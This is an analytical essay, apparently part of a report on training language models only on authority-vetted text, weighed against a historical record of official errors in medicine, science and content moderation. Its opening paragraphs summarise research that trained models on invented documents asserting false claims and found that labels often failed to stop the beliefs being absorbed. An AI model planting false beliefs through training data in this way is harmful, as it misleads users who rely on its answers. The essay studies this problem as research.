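Labels may also fail to stop a model from absorbing the falsehoods that a developer has chosen to keep. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that asserted false claims. Adding clear signs that the documents were false weakened the models' belief only when the claims were egregiously false. Other false claims still affected the models' ordinary answers. The model in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment also partly absorbed statements tagged as unreliable.

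One method in *Believe It or Not* did prevent lasting belief in false documents. The researchers trained the model to pretend that the documents were true, and once they removed that instruction, it no longer believed them. But this requires somebody to know which documents are false before training begins. That is feasible for a known hoax, but not for the back-pain trials, where both sides are kept because the ministry may be mistaken.

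Labels may be more useful on documents that a model reads while answering, because date and correction labels in a prompt help models pick the corrected text. But repetition can outweigh these labels. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting texts with named sources. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

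## How often official bodies have been wrong, and for how long

In the back-pain drug example, the best policy depends on how often the ministry's recommendations turn out to be wrong. Removing the critics' reports does little harm if one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, but if one in three is wrong, many patients would be better off with a model trained on those reports.

It also matters how long an error lasts, and why. A body makes an honest error when it endorses a claim that nobody can yet refute. Correction is slow when the body takes years to act on good evidence against the claim. In active suppression, the body silences or punishes the people who hold that evidence. A single claim can go through all three stages, starting as an honest mistake and ending as a doctrine that the police enforce.

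Histories of error naturally collect scandals, and a list of scandals can't show how often authorities are right. Medicine keeps the best counts.

### How often established treatments fail a test

A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or simpler one. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) looked for reversals in every original article that one leading journal published between 2001 and 2010. HospiMedica's *Reversal of Established Medical Practice Common* reports that 363 of the 2,044 articles tested an established practice. Of those, 146 (40 per cent) reversed the practice, 138 (38 per cent) reaffirmed it and the rest were inconclusive.

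Some of the same researchers later found 396 reversals in up to 15 years of articles from three journals (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*). That is 6 per cent of the 7,036 articles they read, 13 per cent of the 3,017 randomised trials, or 24 per cent of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice. The last figure is the most relevant to a vetting body, which would be approving established practices. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found a lower rate, with 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13 per cent.

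Some of these practices had official backing. National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the leg. A trial of about 2,500 patients, published in 2009, found clots in 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 per cent of those who didn't. The stockings also caused harm, as 5 per cent of patients who wore them had adverse events, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't.

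These findings don't show that a quarter of medicine is wrong, because trials are expensive and researchers mostly test practices that somebody already doubts. They don't test whether people with type 1 diabetes need insulin, for example. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted practices as "established" even if only some doctors had adopted them. Systematic reviews, which pool all the trials on a question, confirmed 53 per cent of their reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

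Guidelines are closer to what a vetting body would approve, and they seem to be wrong less often. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared successive versions of guidelines on 129 topics, published between 1990 and 2019, and found 11 reversals in 10 of the guidelines. Each guideline contains many recommendations, so the reversal rate per recommendation must be well below 10 in 129. But under the paper's narrow definition, a reversal required a society to advise against something it had once recommended and not replace it with a new recommendation.

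According to Internal Medicine World Report, Neuman and colleagues followed 619 heart-guideline recommendations of the strongest class into the next version of each guideline. The medical societies kept 495 of them (80 per cent), downgraded or reversed 57 (9 per cent) and dropped 67 (11 per cent). Recommendations based on several randomised trials lasted best, so a vetting body could use the evidence behind its own text to decide how far to trust it.

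A corpus of such guidelines would therefore contain mostly sound advice. But the issuing authority would weaken or reverse about 90 of every thousand firm recommendations at the next revision. These counts also omit undiscovered errors, and some known errors remain in use. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that 157 guideline documents had drawn on reviews distorted by retracted trials.

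### Peanuts and advice without evidence

Reversal rates don't show how long an error lasts or what happens to the people who notice it. The table gives dates for seven cases.

| Subject | Official position | Strong contrary evidence | Change of position | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut allergy | Keep peanuts from high-risk infants until age three, 1998–2000 | 2015 | Withdrawn in Britain in 2009, reversed in the US in 2015–17 | Honest error |
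| Infant sleep | Babies should sleep on their fronts, from 1943 | From 1970 | 1988–91 | Slow correction |
| Spread of COVID-19 | The virus is not airborne, March 2020 | During 2020 | In stages, July 2020 to December 2021 | Slow correction |
| Origin of COVID-19 | Facebook removes claims that the virus is man-made, February 2021 | None decisive | May 2021 | Premature certainty |
| The Earth's motion | The Roman Index suspends Copernicus's book, 1616 | 1729 | 1758–1835 | Suppression |
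| Genetics | The Soviet Union outlaws it, 1948 | Before 1948 | 1964–65 | Suppression |
| HIV | South Africa's president doubts that it causes AIDS, from 1999 | Before 1999 | 2002–08 | Government rejection of established science |

The advice on peanuts began as a reasonable guess. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics told parents of high-risk infants (those with an allergic parent or sibling) to withhold peanuts until age three. Kusari, Han and Eichenfield (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity*, note that this advice rested on expert consensus, without clinical evidence. The Academy reasoned that avoiding peanuts could do little harm because children don't need them for a healthy diet. European guidelines from 1999 had suggested waiting only until five months.

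Researchers got their first good clue when they noticed that Jewish children in Britain had far more peanut allergy than those in Israel, where parents often gave babies a peanut snack called Bamba. They followed it up with a trial called LEAP, which excluded infants who already reacted strongly to a peanut skin test and randomly assigned 640 others with severe eczema or an egg allergy to eat peanut regularly or avoid it. According to *Prevention of Food Allergy*, 17.2 per cent of the children who avoided peanut were allergic to it at age five, compared with 3.2 per cent of those who ate it.

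No one silenced the critics in this case. British officials had given similar advice in 1998, and *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* reports that it was withdrawn in 2009 for lack of evidence. According to American guidelines of 2010, there was also too little evidence to justify delay. For several years, parents had no replacement for the old advice. New guidelines followed within two years of LEAP's publication in 2015.

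The harm done by the error is hard to estimate. *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* puts peanut allergy at 0.4 per cent of American children in 1999 and about 2 per cent in 2010. But the advice was a response to allergies that were already rising. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported in 2025 that, after the reversal, diagnoses in a large network of American clinics fell from 0.79 to 0.45 per cent of young children. That is consistent with the trial, although a comparison over time can't rule out other causes.

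### Front sleeping and two unread studies

*Baby and Child Care*, by the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock, was one of the best-known guides for parents. In 1955 it recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs, but in 1956 it switched to recommending their fronts. Spock argued that a baby on its back might choke on vomit and flatten its head. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, read 83 books and pamphlets on baby care and found that some recommended front sleeping from 1943 until 1988. They call the reasoning behind this advice "extrapolation from untested theory".

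An early warning had come in 1944, when a New York pathologist, Harold Abramson, noticed that two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down. The state began a campaign against front sleeping. The next year a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with blankets or a rubber sheet and found that only the rubber sheet reduced the oxygen they breathed. Woolley also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty, and the campaign soon ended.

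By 1970 two studies had compared babies who died of sudden infant death syndrome with healthy babies from the same areas. Gilbert and colleagues later combined them and found that front sleeping roughly tripled the odds of death compared with back sleeping. The data were compatible with anything from a 15 per cent increase to a sevenfold one, so an authority in 1970 could reasonably have asked for more research. But nobody combined the two studies at the time, and no study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several teams had collected the data.

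The advice also made its own harm harder to detect, because families at low risk were more likely to follow it. Suppose there are equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk families, and front sleeping triples the risk in both groups, from 1 to 3 deaths per thousand babies in the first and from 3 to 9 in the second. If doctors recommend front sleeping, and 80 per cent of low-risk families but only 40 per cent of high-risk families comply, front sleepers die at a rate of 5 per thousand and back sleepers at 2.5, so front sleeping appears only to double the risk. If doctors recommend back sleeping and the same shares comply, the rates are 7.5 and about 1.7, and the risk appears to be four and a half times as great. The real studies show a similar pattern, with a combined odds ratio of 2.95 before the advice changed and 6.91 afterwards.

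Deaths from sudden infant death syndrome fell by 50 to 70 per cent in many countries after governments told parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the earlier advice to use that position caused about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the figure for England and Wales crude because it assumes that the lower death rate seen after the campaign would have applied throughout the period. *Sleeping Position* (2026), a research summary by the British charity the Lullaby Trust, notes that the syndrome's death rate had stayed roughly level while infant deaths from other causes declined.

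A corpus of approved baby books from 1975 would have included disagreement about sleeping position. A substantial share of the books favoured putting babies to sleep on their front, but others preferred the side or back, and one author had called front sleeping "an American fashion" in 1966 and warned of suffocation. The profession was loosely organised and had no central list of permitted opinions. A vetting body that chose only the most widely respected books could easily have kept Spock's, which favoured front sleeping, and excluded the one with the warning.

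### The World Health Organization and airborne spread

On 11 February 2020 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) told reporters that the new coronavirus was airborne, then withdrew the word shortly afterwards. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* reports that countries then used scarce protective suits in what looked like excessive caution, and that on 28 March the WHO posted a "fact check" stating that COVID-19 was not airborne and calling claims to the contrary misinformation.

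*Changing views of how COVID spreads* lists the dates on which the WHO revised its position. On 9 July 2020 the WHO conceded that spread through fine particles in crowded indoor spaces "cannot be ruled out". In October it accepted that this did happen. In April 2021 it added that the particles could remain suspended in the air, and on 23 December 2021 it used the word "airborne". The WHO took a little over three months to correct itself partially and 21 months to do so plainly.

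The scientists who disagreed kept their jobs but struggled to be heard. According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, the aerosol researchers Junji Cao and Lidia Morawska wrote a warning early in the pandemic. Two influential journals rejected it on the grounds that the authorities already knew how the virus spread, and a third published it two months later. A group of 36 experts petitioned the WHO on 1 April without success. *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation* reports that when 239 scientists signed an open letter in July, the WHO replied that their evidence was unconvincing.

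The two rejections are a problem for any scheme that treats peer review as independent of official advice, because the journals deferred to the authorities that the authors were trying to correct. A corpus of peer-reviewed papers from March 2020 would have lacked the warning, even though no official had asked anyone to leave it out.

*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the mistake to 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin declared airborne infection very unlikely. Chapin was fighting the old belief that foul air caused most disease. He had good reason to attack that belief, but his conclusion became a rule. For the next fifty years, experts thought airborne spread was negligible or minor for every major respiratory disease. After a 1962 demonstration with tuberculosis, they still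 accepted airborne spread only for diseases that obviously infected people in other rooms.

Morawska is one of the paper's authors, so this is partly one side's account of the dispute. But a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, cited in *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, also faulted international authorities for taking many months to acknowledge airborne spread. The WHO's chief scientist at the time later called the delay her biggest regret. Nobody has a reliable count of the resulting deaths. Jimenez and colleagues argue that earlier acceptance would have brought better masks and ventilation sooner, and less spending on disinfecting surfaces.

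### Facebook's list of false claims

Facebook's pandemic rules are the closest precedent for a filter that removes text because an authority has judged it false. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, the company extended the list of claims it would delete (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). It added the claim that "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured", and claims that vaccines don't work, cause autism or are more dangerous than the disease. Groups and accounts that repeated these claims risked removal.

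On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook stopped deleting the claim that the virus was man-made, citing "ongoing investigations". Cyprus Mail's *Facebook no longer removes posts calling the coronavirus man made* (2021) adds that President Biden had just ordered American intelligence agencies to look for answers. No one had shown that the virus was man-made. But officials now openly treated its origin as contested, whereas the February list had treated it as settled.

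The company kept its bans on the vaccine claims, so the episode is poor evidence that such lists are usually wrong. But it does show that a list can treat an unresolved question the same way as well-tested findings. A person who believed the official announcements in March 2021 would have thought the origin of the virus was as certain as the safety of vaccines.

Automation would also have multiplied any mistake. In March 2020 Facebook attached warnings to about 40 million posts based on some 4,000 fact-checking articles, or about 10,000 posts per article. It found the posts by detecting near copies of the checked stories, much as developers detect duplicate pages in a training corpus, so a single wrong judgement could affect thousands of documents. The warnings at least left the posts in place, but Facebook said that 95 per cent of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view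 the post.

### Copernicus and the limits of ink

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus argued in *De revolutionibus* that the Earth moves around the Sun. In 1616 the Roman Catholic Church placed the book on its Index of Prohibited Books pending corrections. The evidence was then mixed. Galileo's telescope had shown that Venus circles the Sun, but this also fit a rival theory in which the planets circled the Sun and the Sun circled the Earth. If the Earth moved, the stars should also have appeared to shift slightly over the year, and no one had seen them do so.

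The Church's belief that the Earth stands still may have been an honest error, but it lasted as long as it did because the Church punished people who argued against it. The Inquisition tried Galileo in 1633, forced him to recant and held him under house arrest until he died in 1642. When the French philosopher René Descartes heard of the verdict, he withheld a book that assumed the Earth moves. In 1729 the English astronomer James Bradley reported a small yearly change in the apparent positions of stars that only a moving Earth could readily explain. The Church dropped its general ban on books teaching the Earth's motion in 1758 and removed Copernicus's book from the Index of Forbidden Books in 1835, more than a century after Bradley's discovery.

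The censorship was surprisingly light. SpaceNews reports that the Inquisition did not ban the book outright because the Church might need its observations to adjust the calendar. Instead, a decree of 1620 ordered changes in ten places, mostly to present the Earth's motion as a hypothesis. These changes were closer to labelling a disputed claim than to deleting it, although the label was false and challenging it was dangerous.

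The American astronomer Owen Gingerich spent decades tracking down surviving copies of Copernicus's book to see which ones their owners had altered. His census covers 601 copies of the first two editions, about half of all those printed, according to the London Review of Books' *The Book Nobody Read*. Owners had "corrected" about 60 per cent of the copies that were in Italy at the time of the decree. Times Higher Education's *On a paper trail of Copernican revolutionaries* reports that far fewer readers in France complied. Galileo did amend his own copy, but according to the website PCPS-CE, he struck through the words with a line so thin that they stayed legible. A Jesuit college in Poznań made its corrections much more thoroughly.

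The book survived the authority's mistake because it existed on paper. The censors needed hundreds of owners to cooperate, many of whom were out of reach or half-hearted, and text struck out with a faint line could still be read. A developer can remove a document from a training corpus without anyone's help, and none of the removed text reaches the model. Copies outside the corpus survive, so future historians would lose nothing.

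### Soviet genetics

Soviet geneticists suffered much harsher treatment. In the 1930s the agronomist Trofim Lysenko won political support by promising to improve harvests quickly. He rejected genes, although experiments on fruit flies had given good evidence for them in the 1910s, and claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by their surroundings. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, a plant geneticist who had built one of the world's largest seed collections, and he died in prison in 1943.

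In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his views. Institutes then dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and withdrew textbooks. Nearly 300 scientists signed a letter against him in 1955, but he kept official support until the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. Lysenko lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics the following year. Soviet biology lost roughly a generation of training and research to the ban on genetics. The ban's effect on harvests is harder to establish, because collectivisation and bad weather also damaged them.

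An open corpus of Soviet text from 1955 would have been almost as misleading as an approved one. Geneticists couldn't publish, so a developer would have found little of their work to collect. Tilde's team made the same point about Russian web pages on the war in Ukraine. Only text from abroad would have given a model a fair account of genetics.

### Thalidomide, tobacco and HIV

Official gatekeeping has also saved people from great harm. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 an American firm applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, despite pressure from the firm. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects.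 It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases from trial tablets that the firm had already given to doctors, and others from tablets bought abroad.

Kelsey could withhold approval of thalidomide without knowing that it damaged fetuses, because the company hadn't shown it to be safe. A vetting body that applied the same rule to official advice would have refused to approve the recommendations to avoid peanuts or to lay babies on their fronts, since neither had been properly tested. Kelsey's caution also depended on a doctor's letter in the *British Medical Journal*, which she read in early 1961. The doctor suspected that thalidomide was damaging patients' nerves, and Kelsey asked the company about it. She might have missed the letter if her sources had been limited to what other countries' authorities endorsed.

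On tobacco, it was the dissenters who misled the public. American and British studies published in 1950 found a strong link between smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954, the American cigarette companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that questioned the evidence and promised to fund research. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. A 1969 internal memo at one company summarized the strategy as "Doubt is our product." In 2006, a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

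A corpus vetted by the Surgeon General from 1964 onwards would have excluded much of this material, and a model trained on that corpus would have given smokers better advice. Such vetting would have helped less before 1964, because the Surgeon General had not yet committed to a position. Vetting by type of source, such as admitting all peer-reviewed papers, would have done worse. The tobacco industry paid real scientists to do genuine research that would create doubt, and respectable journals published many of the studies. Labels showing who paid for each study would have been more useful than a judgement about the journal.

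In South Africa, the government itself sided with dissenters from the scientific consensus on AIDS. Scientists had identified HIV as the cause of the disease by 1984, and effective drug combinations had been available since 1996. But President Thabo Mbeki questioned the safety of AIDS drugs from 1999, and the next year he appointed an advisory panel that included people who denied that HIV caused AIDS. The health minister recommended garlic, lemon and beetroot for people with HIV. More than 5,000 scientists signed a declaration in 2000 affirming that HIV causes AIDS. Campaigners took the government to court, and in July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to provide a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. A national treatment programme started in 2004, but the health minister stayed in office until 2008.

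Researchers at Harvard compared South Africa's treatment programme with those of Botswana and Namibia. In 2008 they estimated that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, and that about 35,000 babies had been born with HIV because of it. The death estimate depends on how fast South Africa could realistically have distributed the drugs, but it far exceeds the number of deaths in Britain from putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

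Both sides of the argument about vetting can use this case. Few scientists supported HIV denial, and a corpus approved by the WHO or by South Africa's own medical researchers would have excluded it. But the denial came from the country's health ministry. A model trained only on text that the ministry approved in 2002 could have recommended beetroot and left out the 5,000 signatures. More recently, political changes to official health pages in the United States have made it similarly difficult to treat a government's website as the standard.

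### Which errors vetted text would copy

An honest error gets into almost any corpus. In 2005 nobody had shown that eating peanuts early prevents allergy, so there was no correction for a vetting body to exclude. An open corpus might have included Israeli parents' remarks about feeding their babies Bamba, a peanut snack, but it would also have included thousands of pages repeating the official advice. Vetting makes little difference to such errors until the first contrary reports appear and the vetting body has to decide whether to admit them.

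Vetting does the most damage while an error is being slowly corrected, because by then the evidence exists and a corpus could include it. Whether the corpus includes it depends on what the authority approves. A 1975 corpus that contained medical journals as well as advice to parents would have included both early studies of sleeping position. A model that learned from frequency would probably still have repeated Spock's advice, because the studies would have been two papers among a great many. But a reader or a retrieval system could have found them, which would have been impossible in a corpus limited to official recommendations.

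Active suppression is much rarer in modern medicine than ordinary delay, but it corrupts vetted text more thoroughly. It also corrupts much of the open text, because people stop writing what could send them to prison. In the counts of reversed treatments, researchers tested official advice and published their findings in leading journals, and the practice often fell out of use, though slowly. Those counts come from countries where doctors can contradict a guideline without losing their jobs, so they are weak evidence of how a ministry would perform where doctors can't.

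Frequent retraining would not by itself shorten any of these delays. If a developer had trained a new model every year from 1970 only on the advice in leading baby books, the models would have kept recommending front sleeping for almost two decades.

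## Whether a model can see past the errors in its training text

A model trained on those baby books would have given better advice if it could have worked out for itself that front sleeping was dangerous. Vetting would be much safer if models could do this reliably, because an authority's mistakes in the corpus might not reappear in the models' answers.

Whether a model can see past errors in its training text depends partly on the kind of claim. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts from the computer scientists Kalai and Vempala. The publication year of the novel *The Shining*, 1977, is arbitrary. If every document in a corpus gave 1978, a model trained on it would have no way to notice the mistake. The fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 is systematic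 because it follows from rules. A model that has learned to compare decimals can get this right without having read it, and could catch a textbook that got it wrong.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models only on text written before a certain date. Old text keeps the errors of its period, so these models can be used to test how a model learns from mistaken sources. They also show roughly what Roemmele's preference for older text would produce.

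The largest of the three best-known models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose that date because American copyright on older works has expired. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. It has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost 98 per cent of it from books in Harvard's library. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and a corpus of about 22 billion tokens from before 1900.

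Post-training is difficult for these models because example answers written today would teach them modern facts and attitudes. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Anthropic's Claude rate talkie's answers, which they concede made talkie's behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word of an example answer to appear in the old passage it came from, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

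### How researchers test for later knowledge

The experiment is informative only if later knowledge stays out of the corpus. One test measures how probable a model considers descriptions of historical events. The researchers convert the probability of each description into bits and divide by its length in bytes (about one per letter). Each extra bit means half the probability. For a description of 60 letters, a rise of 0.1 bits per byte adds six bits, which makes the description 64 times less probable.

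Levine and colleagues tried this with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and found that surprise began to rise around each old-text model's cut-off date. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, surprise was about the same for events from every period. Part of the rise probably reflects new vocabulary, since a model trained on text up to 1930 would assign a low probability to the word "astronaut" regardless of the event described.

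Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they knew of 1,744 of these events and when they happened. The table shows how often each model gave the right year and some correct detail.

| Model | Events before its cut-off | Events after its cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie | 34.5% | 0.0% |

A model that can recall only one in sixteen of the events before its cut-off could have read about many later ones without the test revealing it, so the second column is less reassuring than it looks. Talkie scored zero on later events, yet Levine and colleagues found that it had picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws.

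Text meant to be excluded from a corpus often gets in through ordinary errors. TypewriterLM mentioned the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the library catalogue dated a long-running series by its first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the project's standard base model included some text from after 1900. An authority trying to keep a rejected opinion out of a corpus would face the same difficulty, and some dissent would probably remain.

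### What these models make of their period's errors

Talkie seems to repeat its sources' prejudices on social questions. The Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor reports that the researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious historical distortions in the model. The article's headline, *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), describes it as exclusionary, racist and sexist. People had published powerful arguments against racism and for women's rights long before 1931, but the presence of this dissent in the period's text evidently didn't prevent the model from producing the prejudices.

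In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from an experiment in which 240 people predicted how either talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would judge morally contested situations. People tend to believe that past societies were more moral than today's. Participants who predicted talkie's judgments held that belief less strongly afterwards than those who predicted GPT-5.5's. The researchers caution that a model like talkie doesn't establish what people in the past believed. Its corpus contains only what somebody printed, kept and scanned.

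Luo and colleagues' questions are about events, so they don't measure how often a model repeats the scientific errors of its period. Continental drift would make a good test. Alfred Wegener's book arguing that continents move appeared in English in 1924, but most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. If talkie's assessment of the arguments favoured Wegener, that would be some evidence that a model can reject a mistaken consensus when its training text includes critics of that consensus.

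GPT-1900's developers tested the model on physics. They trained it further on old physics texts and then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay and the way light knocks electrons out of metal. The version in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and a later version did better. The task was easier than discovering the problems unaided, because people who knew the outcome had picked out the observations that mattered. According to Luo and colleagues, the developers also used answers written by modern models in post-training, which could have brought in later ideas.

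Levine and colleagues tested talkie on computer programming, which was entirely new to it. They showed old-text models some short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie saw a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models improved slowly with size but remained far behind models trained on the web.

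Rediscovering a major theory would be a much harder test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* proposes a formal version in which developers would first submit their system, and an expert committee would then choose a historical breakthrough and supply all the knowledge available before it.

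Today's models trained on old text are too weak for that. On easy school science questions, talkie scored 55.8 per cent and TypewriterLM 43.3 per cent, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 77.4 per cent. Poor scanning is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on machine-scanned text performed only 30 per cent as well as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70 per cent. The researchers think they can collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

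These models are also an imperfect guide to training on vetted text because nobody vetted their sources. Old newspapers and pamphlets contain plenty of disagreements, and an authority in 1930 would have removed many of them. A model trained on what remained would have had even less to help it see past the errors.

### How long an omission lasts

Knowledge left out of pretraining tends to stay missing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about certain dangerous subjects in biology and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models did about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered text, but they lacked the removed knowledge and had not reconstructed it from the ordinary biology that remained. The researchers wanted a durable gap and got one, but removing sound dissent from a corpus could leave a gap that lasts as long. A model might recover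 a general principle more easily than specialised details if the principle follows from other text.

Removing rare facts may also reduce a model's ability to find new ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that a discovery is by definition absent from the training text, so a model can make one only if it gives some probability to statements it has never seen. The share of a corpus made up of facts that appear exactly once is a guide to how much remains unseen, just as a butterfly collector who has caught many species only once can expect to catch new ones.

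Most unseen statements are false, so the researchers separate out a "frontier" of plausible ones. If each statement on the frontier has a probability *p* of being true, a model will make, on average, *p*/(1 − *p*) discoveries for every falsehood it produces there. That is one discovery per falsehood if *p* is one-half, but only one for every four falsehoods if *p* is one-fifth. A model that never risks a falsehood on the frontier will make no discoveries there.

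Researchers tested the idea with models that proposed chemical formulas with required properties, or DNA changes that would alter gene activity. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data and checked the proposals against results from after the models' original training. Increasing that share consistently produced more correct proposals, and greater variety in the data did not explain the effect. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

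In a corpus of 1,000 documents that each state one fact, 300 facts might appear only once. If an authority drops 200 of those 300 because no other source confirms them, the share of documents containing a once-only fact falls from 30 to 12.5 per cent (100 of the remaining 800). The theory predicts fewer discoveries from the smaller corpus, but also fewer invented falsehoods. It gives a reason not to reject a claim merely because only one source makes it, but no reason to keep errors, because it assumes that the training text contains no false statements.

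### Errors in an authoritative proof

Models have found errors in work that experts had accepted for decades. The clearest case concerns finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The theorem that lists them all has a proof of roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the whole proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom called 34 noteworthy.

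The most serious error was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, but it needed a new proof, which Axiom supplied.

A corpus vetted by the world's best group theorists would almost certainly have included the 1986 proof. Axiom's agents also started from the published literature, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the new version follows the original line of argument. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that accepts or rejects each logical step, made the difference. It checks every step regardless of the author's fame or forty years of acceptance, so the agents could not simply copy the false assertion.

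*Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a Fortune story, reports that Axiom's system also found a gap in a 1976 economics theorem by Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. The economist Scott Kominers had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard. When he asked colleagues about the gap, they found the assumption reasonable and supposed that Aumann knew it was true.

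The proof assistant Lean checks only what somebody has written in Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of which came with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error. The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before deciding what it establishes.

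Translation can also make a checked proof differ from the written proof that accompanies it. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A vetting body that admitted every paper with a Lean proof could therefore admit faulty explanations, and a model would learn from those as well as from the code.

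### Whether models make conceptual leaps

A model that can find a false step in an argument may still be unable to replace a whole way of thinking. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof but lack abduction, the ability to propose a new explanation for a surprising fact. He attributes Einstein's theory of gravity to abduction. Einstein had little data, and imagined what an observer in a falling lift would feel. In Zahavy's view, a model with no experience of a physical world could not do the same.

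Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that models lack something but doubt that it is a body. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed units. In their account, classical physics predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy, and Planck had to give up an accepted rule to avoid this absurd result. They conclude that a system abandons a false rule only when keeping it brings a penalty, and that a model answering with fixed parameters incurs none.

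Their history of Planck's work is doubtful. Planck was mainly trying to fit new measurements that the existing formula got wrong, and the infinite-energy problem became famous only later. The popular version is a good example of an error that a corpus of respectable textbooks would pass on. If data prompted Planck's leap, the case for a separate ability beyond reasoning from evidence is weaker. Balani and Panda also cite a reply to Zahavy, which points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction.

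The point about cost applies more strongly to a model that works alone. Axiom's agents had to revise a failed argument because Lean rejected it, and experimental results can push a model to revise in the same way.

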